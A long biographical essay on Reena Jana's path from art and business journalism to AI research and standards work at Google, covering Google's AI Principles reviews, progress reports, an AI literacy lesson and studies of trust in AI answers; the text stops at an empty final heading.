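# Reena Jana: from business and design journalism to responsible AI at Google

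## Journalism and design work before Google

Reena Jana, a former business journalist, is now Head of AI Research & Standards in Google's Trust and Safety division, which deals with misuse and harm in the company's products. Google Research's *Reena Jana* and HumanX, a conference due in March 2027, both list her under this title. Before Google, she wrote about art, design and business, most visibly for the magazine BusinessWeek, and then worked for the design firm frog and for IBM.

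Two terms recur in her career. Content strategy means planning what an organisation publishes, for whom and in what form, such as a checklist for engineers or a short video for customers. "Responsible AI" is a looser term that companies use for their whole effort to keep AI products from harming people or treating them unfairly, including technical research, internal rules and the staff who apply them. In *Lift as you lead*, a post for Google's blog, Jana (2022) described a research team under Marian Croak and an operations and governance team under Jen Gennai, with more than 200 people between them. The term refers to an aim, and often a department, so its use alone is not evidence that a given product meets any particular standard.

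### Columbia, art criticism and *New Media Art*

Jana holds a graduate degree in South Asian studies from Columbia University and completed a journalism fellowship there, according to Confab's *Reena Jana*, a speaker biography from her years at Google. The Org's *Reena Jana*, an undated profile in a third-party directory of company staff, lists the degree as a Master of Arts and adds later study in computer science at the University of Pennsylvania. This is probably the part-time engineering master's that she was still working on, according to the Confab biography. Neither page gives dates for her time at Columbia.

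The first firm date is June 2006, when Jana was a critic and editor in New York. Rhizome's *Release party for New Media Art* (2006), an announcement for the launch of her book that month, lists the publications she had written for, mostly art magazines, including Artforum, Art in America and frieze, but also The New York Times and Wired. Her co-author was Mark Tribe, an artist who taught at Brown University and had founded Rhizome, an online resource for artists working with new technology.

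Tribe and Jana's *New media art* (2006) appeared in an inexpensive illustrated series from the German art publisher Taschen. After an introduction, the book discusses one work at a time. One is Cory Arcangel's *Super Mario Clouds*, a Nintendo game altered until little remained but the clouds drifting across the sky. The Electronic Disturbance Theater's *Zapatista Tactical FloodNet* was protest software that made many browsers repeatedly reload a target's web page to slow the site down. Ken Goldberg's *Telegarden* let people on the web tend a real garden through a robot arm.

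In *The Last Avant-garde*, an interview that autumn with the critic Domenico Quaranta, Jana explained what connected works as different as a hacked game, a protest tool and a gardening robot. She described New Media art as a movement that ran from roughly 1994 to 2004 and began when the internet became a mass medium and home computers became common. Its artists used the new communication tools to comment on how those tools were affecting society. She distinguished it from "digital art", a label that critics in the late 1990s also gave to painters who animated their pictures for the web. By her account, an altered Nintendo game belongs in the book because the artist has turned a mass-market product into a comment on mass media, while an animated painting does not belong, however clever the programming. She also called the movement avant-garde and traced its artists' wish to jar an audience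 back to Dada and Surrealism.

Tribe's test for a movement was that the artists share a name for what they do, have their own venues and publications, and have strategies and concerns in common. Quaranta asked both authors whether calling New Media art a movement was a marketing strategy, and why they had left out the telecommunications art of the 1970s and the computer art of the 1980s. Tribe replied that some of the earlier work was left out for lack of space, and that most computer artists, with many exceptions, had cared more about information technology than about media culture. Jana replied that New Media art was both a subset of two wider categories, media art and "art and technology", and a category of its own.

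A reader named Eric Dymond commented under the interview that the claim of a movement was "absolute rubbish". He had spent time at the McLuhan Centre during that period, and thought people there would have noticed a split between computer art and New Media art if one had existed. He saw the authors' circle as New York art students pushing into a field others had opened. Most of his criticism is aimed at Tribe and much of it is abuse, but his complaint about boundaries has some force, because a definition that starts with the popular internet leaves out anyone who used similar tools earlier. Tribe gave a reason for drawing the line there, while Jana's reply only restates the categories.

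A short and friendlier review, also titled *New Media Art*, praised the introduction and the attention to computation, including works built on port scanning (probing a computer for open connections) and packet sniffing (reading network traffic). The reviewer regretted the omission of some of the purest software art, such as deliberately obscure code. Tribe and Jana's manuscript also became the basis of an open wiki, which dusan (2009), in *Mark Tribe, Reena Jana*, described as a resource that artists, curators and students could extend under a licence for non-commercial sharing. The open format suited the book because, according to Rhizome's summary, its subjects often used appropriation and free exchange, and often addressed privacy, identity and the commercial use of technology.

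Jana also told Quaranta that the low price, the small format and what she called an "accessible-yet-informed tone" were meant to widen the audience to include students, collectors and ordinary museum visitors as well as art historians. She was describing content strategy, though she did not call it that. AI does not come up in the interview.

### BusinessWeek

Her biographies next list her as Innovation Department Editor at BusinessWeek, an American business weekly. Bruce Nussbaum, an editor there, had built up its coverage of design. He launched an online Innovation and Design channel in 2005 and a magazine, IN: Inside Innovation, in 2006, according to the design museum Cooper Hewitt (2011). Kathy Rebello, editor-in-chief of the website, made the commercial case in MediaPost's *BusinessWeek Online Adds Style Section*, arguing that as products grow more alike, companies need innovation and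 design to stand out. By January 2009, BusinessWeek's *Innovation & Design* page offered a share index of 25 innovative companies, reviews of cars and games, a job board for designers and an article on why innovation had failed to save the telecoms manufacturer Nortel.

Nussbaum was an advocate for design as well as an editor. Design Observer's *The Road to Hell* (2006), an essay subtitled "Now Paved with Innovation?", counted him among designers' most enthusiastic and highly placed friends, and poked fun at his new magazine's promise of a deep dive into the "innovation/design/creativity space". Jana was therefore writing for a section whose founders already believed that design was good for business.

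Jana's title was department editor, but she did not run the channel. Jessie Scanlon joined as its senior writer and editor in 2005, according to Cooper Hewitt's *Designing Media*, and Helen Walters took over as editor in June 2007, according to MediaPost's *HELEN WALTERS* (2007). "Department editor" was largely a writer's rank. Gary Weiss, a former BusinessWeek writer quoted in Talking Biz News' *BusinessWeek loses its identity* (2010), recalled that in 2004 about 35 people held titles from senior writer to department editor, and that all of them wrote articles and most edited occasionally. In January 2009 Jana was one of five people on the innovation team, according to the staff note beside Arndt's *Creative Capitalism Vs. Malaria*.

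Jana wrote repeatedly about the recession. On 21 January 2008, according to Social Media Today's *Reena Jana*, she published a blog post asking whether design would still draw customers in a downturn. Social Media Today reprinted the post from another blog. Most of it consists of questions, such as whether people would use free online software instead of buying the latest version of Word, and whether they would still want a MacBook Air or designer clothes at Target. Its only proposition, near the end, is a guess that a recession might push designers towards cheaper and tougher materials, and towards gadgets that owners could update instead of replacing. She cited no evidence for it.

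Fourteen months later, Jana (2009) described a case in *Innovation Trickles in a New Direction*. General Electric was about to sell Americans an electrocardiograph, a machine that records the heart's electrical activity, which it had developed for doctors in India and China the year before. The MAC 800 ran on batteries, weighed six pounds and cost $2,500, 80% less than machines with similar capabilities. Jana used the term "trickle-up innovation" for designing a cheap product for a poorer market first, then repackaging it for rich countries, where the recession had made buyers keen on bargains. Some multinationals were now doing this, although they had usually designed for rich customers and passed older models down to poorer countries. C.K. Prahalad, a strategy professor at the University of Michigan, told her that the flow of innovation from the United States to other countries was starting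 to reverse.

The article also addressed the worry that a $2,500 machine would eat into sales of GE's expensive ones. GE planned to market it to new buyers: primary-care doctors, rural clinics and visiting nurses. The company forecast only $2.5 million in first-year American sales, or about a thousand machines at the list price. A reader's summary under the same headline, *Innovation Trickles in a New Direction* (2009), dates the article to 11 March and lists Xerox, Hewlett-Packard and Nestlé among its other examples of the pattern. A launch and a forecast show what companies hoped for in March 2009, when it was too early for sales figures to confirm those hopes.

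Her article in the issue of 14 December 2009 was about jugaad, Hindi slang for improvising a solution out of whatever is at hand. SAP's *cafe innovation are you ready to employ the jugaad approach* (2009) gives its print headline as "From India, the Latest Management Fad", and *India's Next Global Export* (2009), a blog post from that week, reproduces much of the text. One example was a villager who turned an irrigation pump into the engine of a wooden cart. Jana reported that the Tata Group and Infosys had grown on this style of invention, that Best Buy, Cisco and Oracle were trying it, and that McKinsey's consultants had begun to recommend it to clients.

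In the same article, Jana also warned that jugaad could be a fad, and that cheap, improvised invention can mean "cutting corners, disregarding safety, or providing shoddy service". M.S. Krishnan, a business professor at Michigan, warned that the word covers getting something done even through corruption, and that companies had to pursue it "with regulations and ethics in mind". Robert Wolcott of Northwestern University doubted that it differed from old-fashioned Yankee ingenuity, and thought a consulting industry built on it was close to a contradiction. Jana noted that several of the advocates she quoted taught the method or worked for companies that used it, and described a cottage industry of jugaad instruction. Her warning about safety is better read as a business reporter's caution about a management trend than as an early sign of her later work, because Krishnan was talking about companies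 and bribes, and neither he nor Jana was discussing software that makes decisions.

Her shorter pieces covered more varied subjects. She interviewed the architect David Rockwell about hotel design in the downturn, and Branding Strategy Insider's *Brand Transformability In A Down Economy* (2009) picked up his idea of holding cooking classes in hotel kitchens. She wrote about Chanel's cancelled touring art gallery. In January 2009 she covered a telephone survey of 501 American teenagers. Only 5% called scientists "nerdy", but she focused on the finding that 85% said they were interested in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, while two-thirds suggested that they lacked mentors in those fields.

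### frog and IBM

In another post that month, Jana reported that Intel, which wanted to sell low-power chips for shop tills and information kiosks, had hired the San Francisco-based design firm frog to study users and produce a striking prototype. She later joined frog as executive editor. She still had a byline in BusinessWeek in December 2009. By March 2010, Bloomberg owned the magazine, which by Weiss's count had three writers left in New York. Her biographies give no date or reason for her move to frog. The Org's profile lists an editor's role at Bloomberg News, which may be the BusinessWeek job under its new owner or a separate one.

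From here on, the record consists of biographies, which are weaker evidence than articles. They are reasonable evidence that Jana held a post, but poor evidence of when she held it or what she achieved in it. Speakers normally write or approve these notes themselves and choose what will interest the audience. Rhizome's 2006 notice, for an art audience, listed art magazines, while the Confab biography, for people who plan content, listed her blogging for Harvard Business Review, Fortune and CBS.com. Organisers also update biographies carelessly. The heading of the World Economic Forum's page *Reena Jana* places her in Trust and Safety, but the text below it still places her in an earlier Google team.

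According to The Org, Jana led "thought leadership" strategy at frog, which in a design firm means publishing articles and talks that show clients how the firm thinks. The World Economic Forum's *Reena Jana* lists two jobs at IBM, narrative strategy lead on the Strategic Editorial & Creative team and product owner at the Design Lab, but does not name the product. A product owner decides what a software team should build and in what order, so this job was a step from describing products towards making them. The biography starts with the present and works backwards, and it puts the Design Lab first, which suggests that she held that job later.

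NEW INC's biography *Reena Jana*, written after she had joined Google, links her work at BusinessWeek, frog and IBM through the theme of "intersectional innovation", the idea that designing for underrepresented groups can produce something better for everybody. Her journalism supports this in part. GE's electrocardiograph fits the pattern, since it was made for doctors in India and China and turned out to suit rural clinics in the United States. But in 2009 Jana explained this in terms of price and profit, and she wrote about emerging markets with several billion potential customers rather than underrepresented groups. Her post about teenagers comes closer to the biography's theme. After giving figures on mentors, she asked whether journalists ought to do better at covering innovators "beyond the usual suspects".

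## Posts at Google and the Responsible Innovation team

Jana's biographies do not include the date she joined Google. She was on the Responsible Innovation team by 2022, the first firm date for her time at the company. Google founded the team in 2018 to put into practice its AI Principles, the company's published statement of how it will develop and use AI.

### Titles and outside roles

An undated mentor page from NEW INC, the New Museum's incubator for art and technology, lists Jana as Head of Content Strategy for Responsible Innovation. At the Confab conference in 2022 she was the team's Head of Content & Partnerships. By 2024 she was Head of AI Transparency in Trust and Safety, according to SXSW's speaker page, *Reena Jana* (2024). An undated World Economic Forum biography gives the longer title Head of "AI Transparency & Standards". CES's *Reena Jana* (2026) gives her current title,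 Head of AI Research & Standards, and lists a session on 5 January 2026.

Jana's job titles at Google have shifted away from publishing. According to Google Research, she now leads a team of senior researchers who study how people use computers and products, and who help shape industry standards for trusted and safe AI.

Two biographies add jobs that are hard to fit into this sequence. According to SXSW, Jana was Google's Creative Lead for Business Inclusion before her transparency post, and belonged to a team that won a Fast Company design award in 2022 for launching a programme called Digital Coaches. But Confab listed her on the Responsible Innovation team that year. Awards can come well after the work, so the inclusion job may have come first, and SXSW may have left out a post between it and the transparency job. An undated biography on a Squarespace site whose owner is unclear calls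 her Head of Product Inclusion, which may be the same job under another name. If the inclusion work came first, she joined Google some time before the earliest of her Responsible Innovation titles, but the biographies do not give the year.

While working on Responsible Innovation, Jana was also editor in chief of PAIR (People + AI Research), a Google initiative on designing AI around its users. She still held that role in 2024. PAIR produces the People + AI Guidebook, a set of methods for product teams. The guidebook came out in May 2019 with contributions from 40 Google product teams, according to Google's 2019 blog post *Responsible AI*. None of the biographies describes what she edited, and those from 2026 omit the role.

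SXSW's page also lists her as a member of Google's "central AI Principles review body" for new AI applications. This is more informative than any of her titles because it implies that she took part in decisions about what Google would release. Google's published accounts of reviews do not name the reviewers, so her part in any particular decision is unknown.

Outside Google, Jana is in a working group on guidelines for deploying models, according to the World Economic Forum. The group is part of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies and civil society groups. HumanX also lists her on the partnership's Enterprise Steering Committee. At the Ad Council, which makes public-service advertising, she rose from member to co-chair of the committee on emerging media and technology. CES and HumanX also list her on the World Economic Forum's Frontier MINDS Impact Council and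 the board of the US Telecommunications Training Institute. Google's *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2025) names the Partnership on AI, the World Economic Forum and the Ad Council as partners of the company, so she probably holds some of these seats as Google's representative. Her posts at two arts non-profits, as board president of the Asian American Arts Alliance and fundraising chair of the photography organisation Baxter Street, are closer to her earlier work as an art critic.

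### What the team did

The AI Principles of 2018 set seven objectives: AI should benefit society, avoid unfair bias, be safe, be accountable to people, protect privacy, meet high scientific standards, and be available for uses that fit the other six. They also listed four things that Google would not build: technologies likely to cause overall harm, weapons, surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms, and anything whose purpose violates international law and human rights.

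The objectives can conflict, so somebody had to interpret them. Google's *AI Principles 2020 Progress update* (2020) gives the example of a product team that protects privacy by collecting less personal data, but then finds it harder to make sure the product treats different groups fairly.

Jen Gennai co-wrote Google's AI Principles in 2017 and founded Responsible Innovation in 2018, according to Stanford Law School's *Head of Responsible Innovation, Google*. She had worked on algorithmic fairness at Google since 2014. According to Google's *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* (2021), the team began with half a dozen full-time staff and drew on user researchers, social scientists, ethicists, human rights specialists and lawyers, some of them part-time.

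Training reached the most people. By mid-2022 more than 32,000 employees had taken some form of AI Principles training, according to Google's *An update on our work in responsible innovation*, and more than 13,000 had tried a set of online puzzles and quizzes that tested whether they remembered the Principles. Much of this training was light, since the self-study course that Google put online in 2020 took an hour. In the more demanding Moral Imagination workshop, a product team spent two days working through the ethical implications of something it might build. By mid-2022, 248 people from 23 product and research teams had taken part. These figures measure only attendance. Google's *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* (2022) cites participants' feedback that the workshops influenced product and research strategy, but gives no example of a product that changed.

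The same team ran an internal hub of case studies and self-service guidance, where most staff also went to request a review. This is content strategy, and it matches Jana's title at the time more closely than any other work described in Google's documents. Google does not name the people who ran the hub.

Gennai's Responsible Innovation team, which led the reviews, was separate from Responsible AI and Human-Centered Technology, the research organisation under Marian Croak. Google formed Croak's group in 2021 to unite researchers working on technical tools, such as software for finding bias in a dataset. The distinction matters when reading about Google's troubles over AI ethics. AI Data & Analytics Network recounts employee protests over Project Maven, the controversial firings of two prominent AI ethics researchers, and a promise to double the AI ethics staff. In its 2021 report, Google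 wrote only that a prominent researcher had "left", and described consolidating dozens of research and technical teams into Croak's organisation, which was "growing to 200 experts". That figure covers the researchers, and the total in Jana's 2022 post covers both groups, so neither gives the size of her team.

### How a review worked

The team's main tool was the AI Principles review, an internal assessment of a planned AI project. Google has explained one case in some detail, a dataset called Dynamic World that uses machine learning on satellite images to map land cover and land use in near real time. It was intended for environmental and social researchers, but a system that monitors land from above can also be used for surveillance, and Google had listed certain kinds of surveillance among the things it would not build.

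A product team could start informally by bringing questions to the experts' office hours or asking for fairness testing. The formal review began with a pre-launch request, which any employee could make. Google wrote in 2020 that staff also searched the project pipeline for risky projects that should be reviewed.

Reviewers then compared the project with the Principles and with earlier cases, and rated its risk. In its 2022 report, Google defined risk as the magnitude of a harm multiplied by its likelihood and frequency. Inherent risk is the risk before any safeguards. Reviewers also weighed the harm of not launching, for instance when a tool might help doctors diagnose a disease. The formula is less exact than it looks, because Google gives no units and no threshold for an unacceptable score, and it is hard to see how anyone could reliably estimate the chance that a stranger will misuse a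 map.

For Dynamic World, a land-cover project, the reviewers used a framework for surveillance cases that they were still piloting. Under this framework, they considered the end use first, then the user (a government, a company or an individual), and finally possible safeguards. Any acceptable use had to satisfy four human rights tests: legitimacy, legality, necessity and proportionality. Google arrived at these tests with help from BSR, which advises companies on human rights. The reviewers also consulted BSR and the World Resources Institute about the project.

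A review could end in approval, approval with conditions, or refusal. When a new application might affect several product areas, the decision passed to the Advanced Technology Review Council, a group of senior research, product and business executives. Dynamic World went ahead. The product team and the reviewers designed several safeguards together, according to Google, and the team released the dataset, the model and the data behind the model under open licences.

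Google published neither the risk rating nor a list of the safeguards. Open licensing is also an odd response to a worry about surveillance, because it lets outsiders check the map but also lets anyone use it. In other reviews, Google chose to withhold models. Its executives decided against open-sourcing text-to-speech models in case someone used them maliciously, and in 2020 reviewers let researchers publish a paper on how to fool deepfake detectors but withheld the model. Google does not explain why it treated Dynamic World differently, but perhaps openness was acceptable there because a land-cover map does not single out a person as a cloned voice does.

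Some reviews did stop products. In 2019 a committee in Google Cloud, which ran its own reviews, concluded that an AI product for judging creditworthiness could disadvantage people by gender or race. It confirmed the decision in 2020, and Cloud later paused custom work of this kind. In 2021 Google reported that reviewers had decided not to release models that create photorealistic faces. In 2022 the company held back its image generator, Imagen, after preliminary tests showed a bias towards lighter skin and a tendency to match professions with Western gender stereotypes. Other companies' image generators could already produce pictures of people, and Google's testers were disappointed that theirs could not.

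It is unclear how often reviews ended in refusal. In 2022 Google wrote that reviewers approved most projects for launch once the teams had applied their suggestions, but it gave no count of refusals. The total number of reviews is also unclear. The mid-2022 update refers to "thousands" since 2019, but Google's *AI Principles Progress Update 2023* (2023) reports more than 500 for that year, more than double the year before. That implies roughly 250 in 2022, a rate too low to produce thousands in three and a half years. The larger figure may include reviews by product areas such as Cloud, or informal consultations, but Google does not explain the difference.

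### From a central team to Trust and Safety

Machine Learning Week's *Jen Gennai*, an undated speaker biography, places the Responsible Innovation team in Google's Global Affairs department. In 2022 Google expanded the team and moved it into the Office of Compliance and Integrity, which works across the whole company. Google called the move a "milestone moment" and said the reason was more centralised governance. The team's new risk framework drew on that office's methods and anticipated regulation in the United States and Europe. Compliance staff can usually require what an advisory team can only recommend, but a focus on compliance may miss projects that meet every requirement and are still bad ideas.

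Generative AI increased the workload. In the 2023 report, Google described folding AI reviews into its general risk management and spreading much of the AI Principles work "across different functions". A company-wide process now checked early product designs against existing law, expected legislation, industry standards and the Principles. By 2024 Jana's title placed her in Trust and Safety. Google appears to have broken up the central team or moved part of it, and to have moved her job as part of that change, but this is an inference from a report and a speaker page, neither of which describes her transfer.

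Gennai no longer works at Google. Sessionize's *Jen Gennai* lists her as Head of Risk and Responsible AI at T3, and GetPodcast introduces her as a consultant who trains business leaders. Many older pages still place her at Google, including the company's own *Jen Gennai, Director of Responsible Innovation*, which says she "now leads" the team. GetPodcast also credits her with drafting the original Principles, but biographies from her time at Google call her a co-author, which is the safer description.

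By then, some investors doubted that the Principles were working. Investor Alliance for Human Rights' *AI Principles and Board Oversight* (2024) argued that Google had not successfully implemented them. Its evidence included an August 2023 New York Times report on a Google project to have generative AI perform at least 21 kinds of task, including giving people life advice. This is weak evidence on its own, because Google's willingness to try such a project does not show that anyone skipped a review. It does support the narrower claim that competition was making the company more willing to trust AI with sensitive work. In 2022 the executive council had reviewed LaMDA, a conversational model, and had put testing and safeguards ahead of releasing it quickly. A year later Google was offering its chatbot, Bard, in 40 languages.

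### The progress reports

Since 2019, Google has published accounts of how it applies the Principles, with shorter mid-year blog posts in some years. Google wrote its *AI Principles 1-Year Progress Update* (2019) to point practitioners to technical work and give everyone else a sense of what the company was doing. The update reprinted the Principles in full and described three reviews. One review led Google Translate to offer both a feminine and a masculine translation for some words, such as "surgeon", instead of picking one.

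The editions up to 2023 kept to this pattern of Principles, training figures, tools and cases, and grew much longer. In *Responsible AI*, from January 2023, Croak and Gennai (2023) presented the 2022 edition as the most comprehensive so far. The mid-year posts were shorter and more practical. Google's *3 emerging practices for responsible generative AI*, from mid-2023, recommended designing for responsibility, testing a product by trying to make it produce bad output, and explaining it simply to users. For example, testers had found that some of Bard's answers could sound like a person, so Google restricted its use of sentences with "I".

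The next edition, published in February 2025, had a new title and structure. Google arranged it under four headings from a framework by NIST, the American standards agency: govern (setting rules), map (identifying risks), measure (testing for them) and manage (reducing them). Google's *Progress Report* (2026), published the following February, concentrates on AI agents, which act on a user's behalf, and on risks from the most advanced models. It also discusses at length benefits such as flood forecasting and eye screening.

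The newer reports contain more about testing. One team of specialists who attack Google's own systems had completed over 150 exercises by the 2025 edition, and completed more than 350 in 2025 alone. But the 2025 and 2026 editions leave out Google's explanations of why it had turned down or held back particular projects, which made the older reports useful to outsiders. Their case studies of individual AI products are about ones that Google released. PC Gamer's *The AI era is no longer a distant promise* was somewhat sceptical of the 2026 report, remarking that companies had often released models with few guardrails and restricted them afterwards.

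Google also rewrote its *AI Principles* in 2025, replacing the seven objectives with three headings: bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress. It also removed the list of things it would not build. Google now promises "appropriate human oversight" and due diligence to keep AI in line with what users want, social responsibility, and accepted norms of international law and human rights.

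The old list was weaker than it looked. Its weapons clause covered only technology whose principal purpose or implementation was to injure people, and Google had warned in 2023 that the list might evolve. But it gave reviewers specific items to cite. The surveillance framework in the Dynamic World case was meant to interpret one of them, and a reviewer with the same worry today would have to argue from a general standard. Jana is on record as a member of the review body in 2024, when the old list still applied.

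Jana has no known credit on these reports and updates. Croak and Gennai signed the January 2023 post. Croak wrote the mid-2021 update with Kent Walker, a senior vice president, according to AI Data & Analytics Network. Laurie Richardson, the vice president in charge of Trust and Safety, signed the 2025 and 2026 forewords. The 2022 report names no author or editor, and the other early editions open without naming one. A head of content might well have worked on such documents, but Jana's job title does not show that she did, so their wording should not count as evidence of her views. The 2022 report does promote "Discover AI in Daily Life", a school lesson later described in a paper credited to Jana and her colleagues.

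## Explaining AI to students and the public

Jana announced "Discover AI in Daily Life" in February 2022, in a Google blog post for Digital Learning Day. The lesson is part of Applied Digital Skills, Google's free series of video courses for schools. It teaches AI literacy, which means knowing where AI is used, roughly how it works and where it fails, without needing to program it. In *An intro to AI, made for students*, Jana (2022) wrote that teachers could use the lesson in many kinds of course, not only computer science. She quoted Patrick Gage Kelley, who co-created and narrates the lesson, comparing AI literacy to the typing that students might have learned 20 or 30 years ago.

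### A lesson without programming

A year later, Jana, Woodruff, Voneche and four other co-authors described the lesson in *Discover AI in Daily Life*, a one-page paper for SIGCSE, a conference on computer science teaching. The lesson has 15 activities, which take one to two hours in total, and pupils can do them in order or separately. Most combine a video with a short task, such as trying an AI tool or answering questions. The authors left out programming and concentrated on where AI affects people's lives, what it can do and what can go wrong. A middle-school student and nine educators from across the United States gave feedback during development, and the authors added more hands-on activities in response, among other changes. Jana is listed fourth of the seven authors. The authors do not say who did what, so her part in the lesson, beyond announcing it, is unknown.

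Allison Woodruff, the first author, is a user experience researcher at Google who studies how people understand and use products. An older USENIX biography, *Allison Woodruff, User Experience Researcher, Google*, places her on the company's Security & Privacy team and mentions fieldwork in places such as museums and street-sweeper maintenance yards. Kelley is a lead researcher in Trust and Safety, according to Google Research's *Patrick Gage Kelley*, and the division's Head of Research Strategy, according to the NDSS Symposium, a computer security conference. He once redesigned privacy policies to look like nutrition labels, an idea that Apple and Google later revived for apps. Annica Voneche, the lesson's learning designer, has continued to write teaching material for Google. In *The AI Curriculum Integration Framework*, Voneche (2025) advises teachers to decide what they want students to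 learn before choosing an AI tool.

One activity uses Quick, Draw!, a game in which a computer guesses what the player is drawing. The pupil gets an object to draw as fast as possible, such as a hockey stick or a feather, and the computer calls out guesses as the drawing takes shape. In Google's transcript, it guesses street light and then stairs for one drawing, and rainbow, circle, moon, potato and pond for another. The pupil then thinks about the results.

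The game is very good at showing pupils, without any mathematics, how AI can produce plausible but wrong guesses. The computer has only the lines on the screen to go on, and a few lines fit many objects, so its guesses are often wrong. The game is less suitable for understanding how AI can learn, which is how Google introduces it, because the learning has already happened by the time the pupil starts to draw.

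Pupils also compose a poem with a tool called Verse by Verse. The activity comes with an explanation of generative AI, which creates new content such as text, images or sound. Google tells pupils that such a system identifies which words commonly follow others and uses this to form new sentences. Google probably added this explanation later, since Jana's announcement came nine months before ChatGPT and did not mention generative AI. The explanation is simplified but useful, because it gives pupils who understand it a reason to expect that some sentences will read well but be false.

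The main project is a visual dictionary in Google Slides, with pictures from AutoDraw and translations from Google Translate. Woodruff and colleagues wrote that the lesson requires only a browser, but in the introductory video Google asks pupils to sign in to a Google account. Google's closing video, *Discover AI in Daily Life Wrap Up*, lists 11 things that pupils have done, six of which are steps in making the presentation, such as pasting in translations and linking slides. It also mentions that AI can affect whether someone gets a job interview. Because the lesson is short, time spent on that example would probably teach a 12-year-old more about why AI needs care than more time linking slides.

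Woodruff and colleagues had a student adviser and nine educators help them judge whether the lesson's structure, pacing and tone suited the audience, but they report no test of what pupils learned. The Alabama education department's website lists the lesson for sixth-graders in an entry titled *Discover AI in Daily Life*, oddly under a standard about assistive technology. The entry makes the lesson easier for teachers to find but doesn't show that it works.

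Chinasa Okolo, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, used the lesson in a workshop for four students in a rural county of New York State in July 2023. *Democratizing AI through Human-Centered AI Literacy Practices* describes the workshop's five three-hour sessions. In the first, each student chose three words, translated them, illustrated them with AutoDraw and presented the slides. In the second, the students trained a small model on data they had gathered and looked for ways to trick it, an exercise that shows more directly than Quick, Draw! how a machine learns. Later sessions covered bias and ChatGPT.

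Before the workshop, the students rated their understanding of how AI works at 3 out of 5 on average. Afterwards, they rated how far they agreed that it had improved. Okolo gives an average of 4.75 and a median of 4.5 for the second question, but four ratings on a five-point scale cannot produce both, so at least one is wrong. The students were also assessing themselves, after all 15 hours of the workshop. The workshop shows that a teacher could fit the lesson into a longer course, but it provides almost no evidence of what the lesson achieves on its own.

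### The trust survey

Google has since added other AI literacy material for schools, including AI Quests, a game made with the Stanford Accelerator for Learning, according to Google's *Our AI Literacy Day recap*. Jana's later research on explaining AI was a survey of the general public that the research institute of the Ad Council, where she co-chairs a committee, ran with Google. The survey report, *Calibrating Trustworthiness in GenAI* (Woodruff, Feldmann and Thompson-Kuhn, 2026), covers what Americans knew and felt about generative AI in 2025 and which explanations they found most helpful. The report's online entry does not show Jana's name, but her Google Research profile lists it among her publications.

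The institute surveyed more than 1,500 people whose mix of ages, races, regions and incomes matched the US census. In the Ad Council's *GenAI Study*, a summary of the results, 58% of respondents said they were very or somewhat familiar with generative AI, and nearly two-thirds used it for personal tasks, work or both. A third considered it extremely or very beneficial, and a third were extremely or very concerned about it. Half trusted its output to some extent, although most acknowledged that mistakes were common.

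The survey also covered in-product statements, the short texts in an app that explain what its AI does or warn that it can be wrong. The statements that did best included information about user feedback and product improvement, and admitted limitations without overemphasising them. The Ad Council's summary omits the survey dates, the wording of the statements and their individual scores. Without the wording, it is hard to know whether respondents rejected warnings in general or only poorly worded ones.

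Jana expressed a similar view ahead of a marketing conference in February 2026. In *Google AI Research Head to Examine Brand Trust and Safety*, an announcement from the Marketing Accountability Standards Board, she said users no longer need to hear "over and over again that AI makes mistakes" and want more information on how to use it. The remark is only about two sentences long and comes from publicity for a talk to marketers, so it would be unfair to treat it as her whole position on warnings.

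The survey supports the first half of the remark. If most people already acknowledge that mistakes are common, another general warning gives them little new information. The second half has less support, because a statement about user feedback and product improvement describes how a company develops its product, and users may learn nothing from it about how to use the product well.

Another difficulty concerns the survey's aim. One of its questions was which statements would help people reach calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches how reliable a system's answers are. Suppose an assistant gets 90 out of 100 answers right. Someone who is 90% confident in every answer has the right amount of trust overall but still cannot tell which ten are wrong. A general reminder that AI makes mistakes can at best correct the overall amount of trust. To identify the wrong answers, the user needs a clue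 that differs between right and wrong ones, such as a cited page that does not support the claim.

Asking people which statement they prefer does not measure any of this. A respondent may find a statement clear and honest but still trust a tool that is right 60% of the time as much as one that is right 95% of the time. A proper test would show people a mix of correct and incorrect answers, vary the statement at random, and measure whether they reject more of the wrong answers without also rejecting more of the right ones. The Ad Council's summary does not mention such a test. Google also benefits from statements that do not put customers off, which does not make the survey's results wrong but is a good reason to want the test.

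### Citations, warnings and explanations

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, came closer to such a test with a randomised experiment on 4,927 people, a sample representative of American adults. Participants saw Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries on its search pages, for nine queries on subjects including gun control, inflation and vaccines for adults. They rated each summary on five qualities, such as accuracy and completeness, and said whether they would share it with a friend. Li and Aral changed only what accompanied the text of the summaries, so any difference in trust came from the presentation.

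Participants trusted the same text less when they believed AI had produced it, which fits Jana's view that people are already wary. However, this was the only result whose statistical significance changed under an alternative test.

Adding references with links increased participants' trust, and the increase did not depend on whether they saw valid references or ones that were broken, invalid or made up. People who often used generative AI were not significantly less affected than people who seldom did. This casts some doubt on the idea that users now know enough about AI's mistakes, because they can know that AI is often wrong and still take a row of links as a sign that a particular answer is right.

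But the experiment does not support adding more warnings either. One version highlighted the model's low-confidence passages in orange, and another also highlighted its high-confidence passages in green. Both reduced trust in the answer, and the orange-only version reduced it more. Participants who saw highlighting also clicked less and spent less time on the results. A useful warning would make people check an answer, but the highlighting seems to have made them lose interest in it. A designer would hope that participants shifted their trust from the orange passages to the green ones, but they rated each answer as a whole, so their ratings cannot show whether this happened.

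Li and Aral also tested an explanation that Google displayed with AI Overviews. Of everything in the experiment, it most resembles the statements that the Ad Council's respondents preferred. It described how the feature worked, gave pros and cons, and stated that high-quality web results significantly reduced problems such as hallucination, the tendency of AI models to invent things. On average, the explanation had no effect on trust. It did increase trust among people who had never used generative AI, even though the answers were no more accurate than before. A statement that mentions limitations gently may therefore serve mainly to reassure the readers who have the least experience to judge it by.

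The experiment is a limited test of Jana's remark. Li and Aral varied whether the citations were sound but not whether the answers were true, so the results don't show how people respond to false answers. All the queries were about public affairs, and people may be more or less careful when choosing a phone. Li and Aral point out that only search companies, such as Google, can run such experiments on real users, and they think those companies are unlikely to publish the results.

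Jana says people want to be taught how to use AI search, but none of the designs in the experiment did this. Such teaching could include advice to open the link and check whether the page supports the sentence that cites it. That advice would address the mistake that Li and Aral's participants made, unlike a general reminder that AI can be wrong. People might not follow it, though, since the participants who trusted AI answers most also spent the least time examining them.

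## The 2025 paper on what AI rules can borrow from other fields

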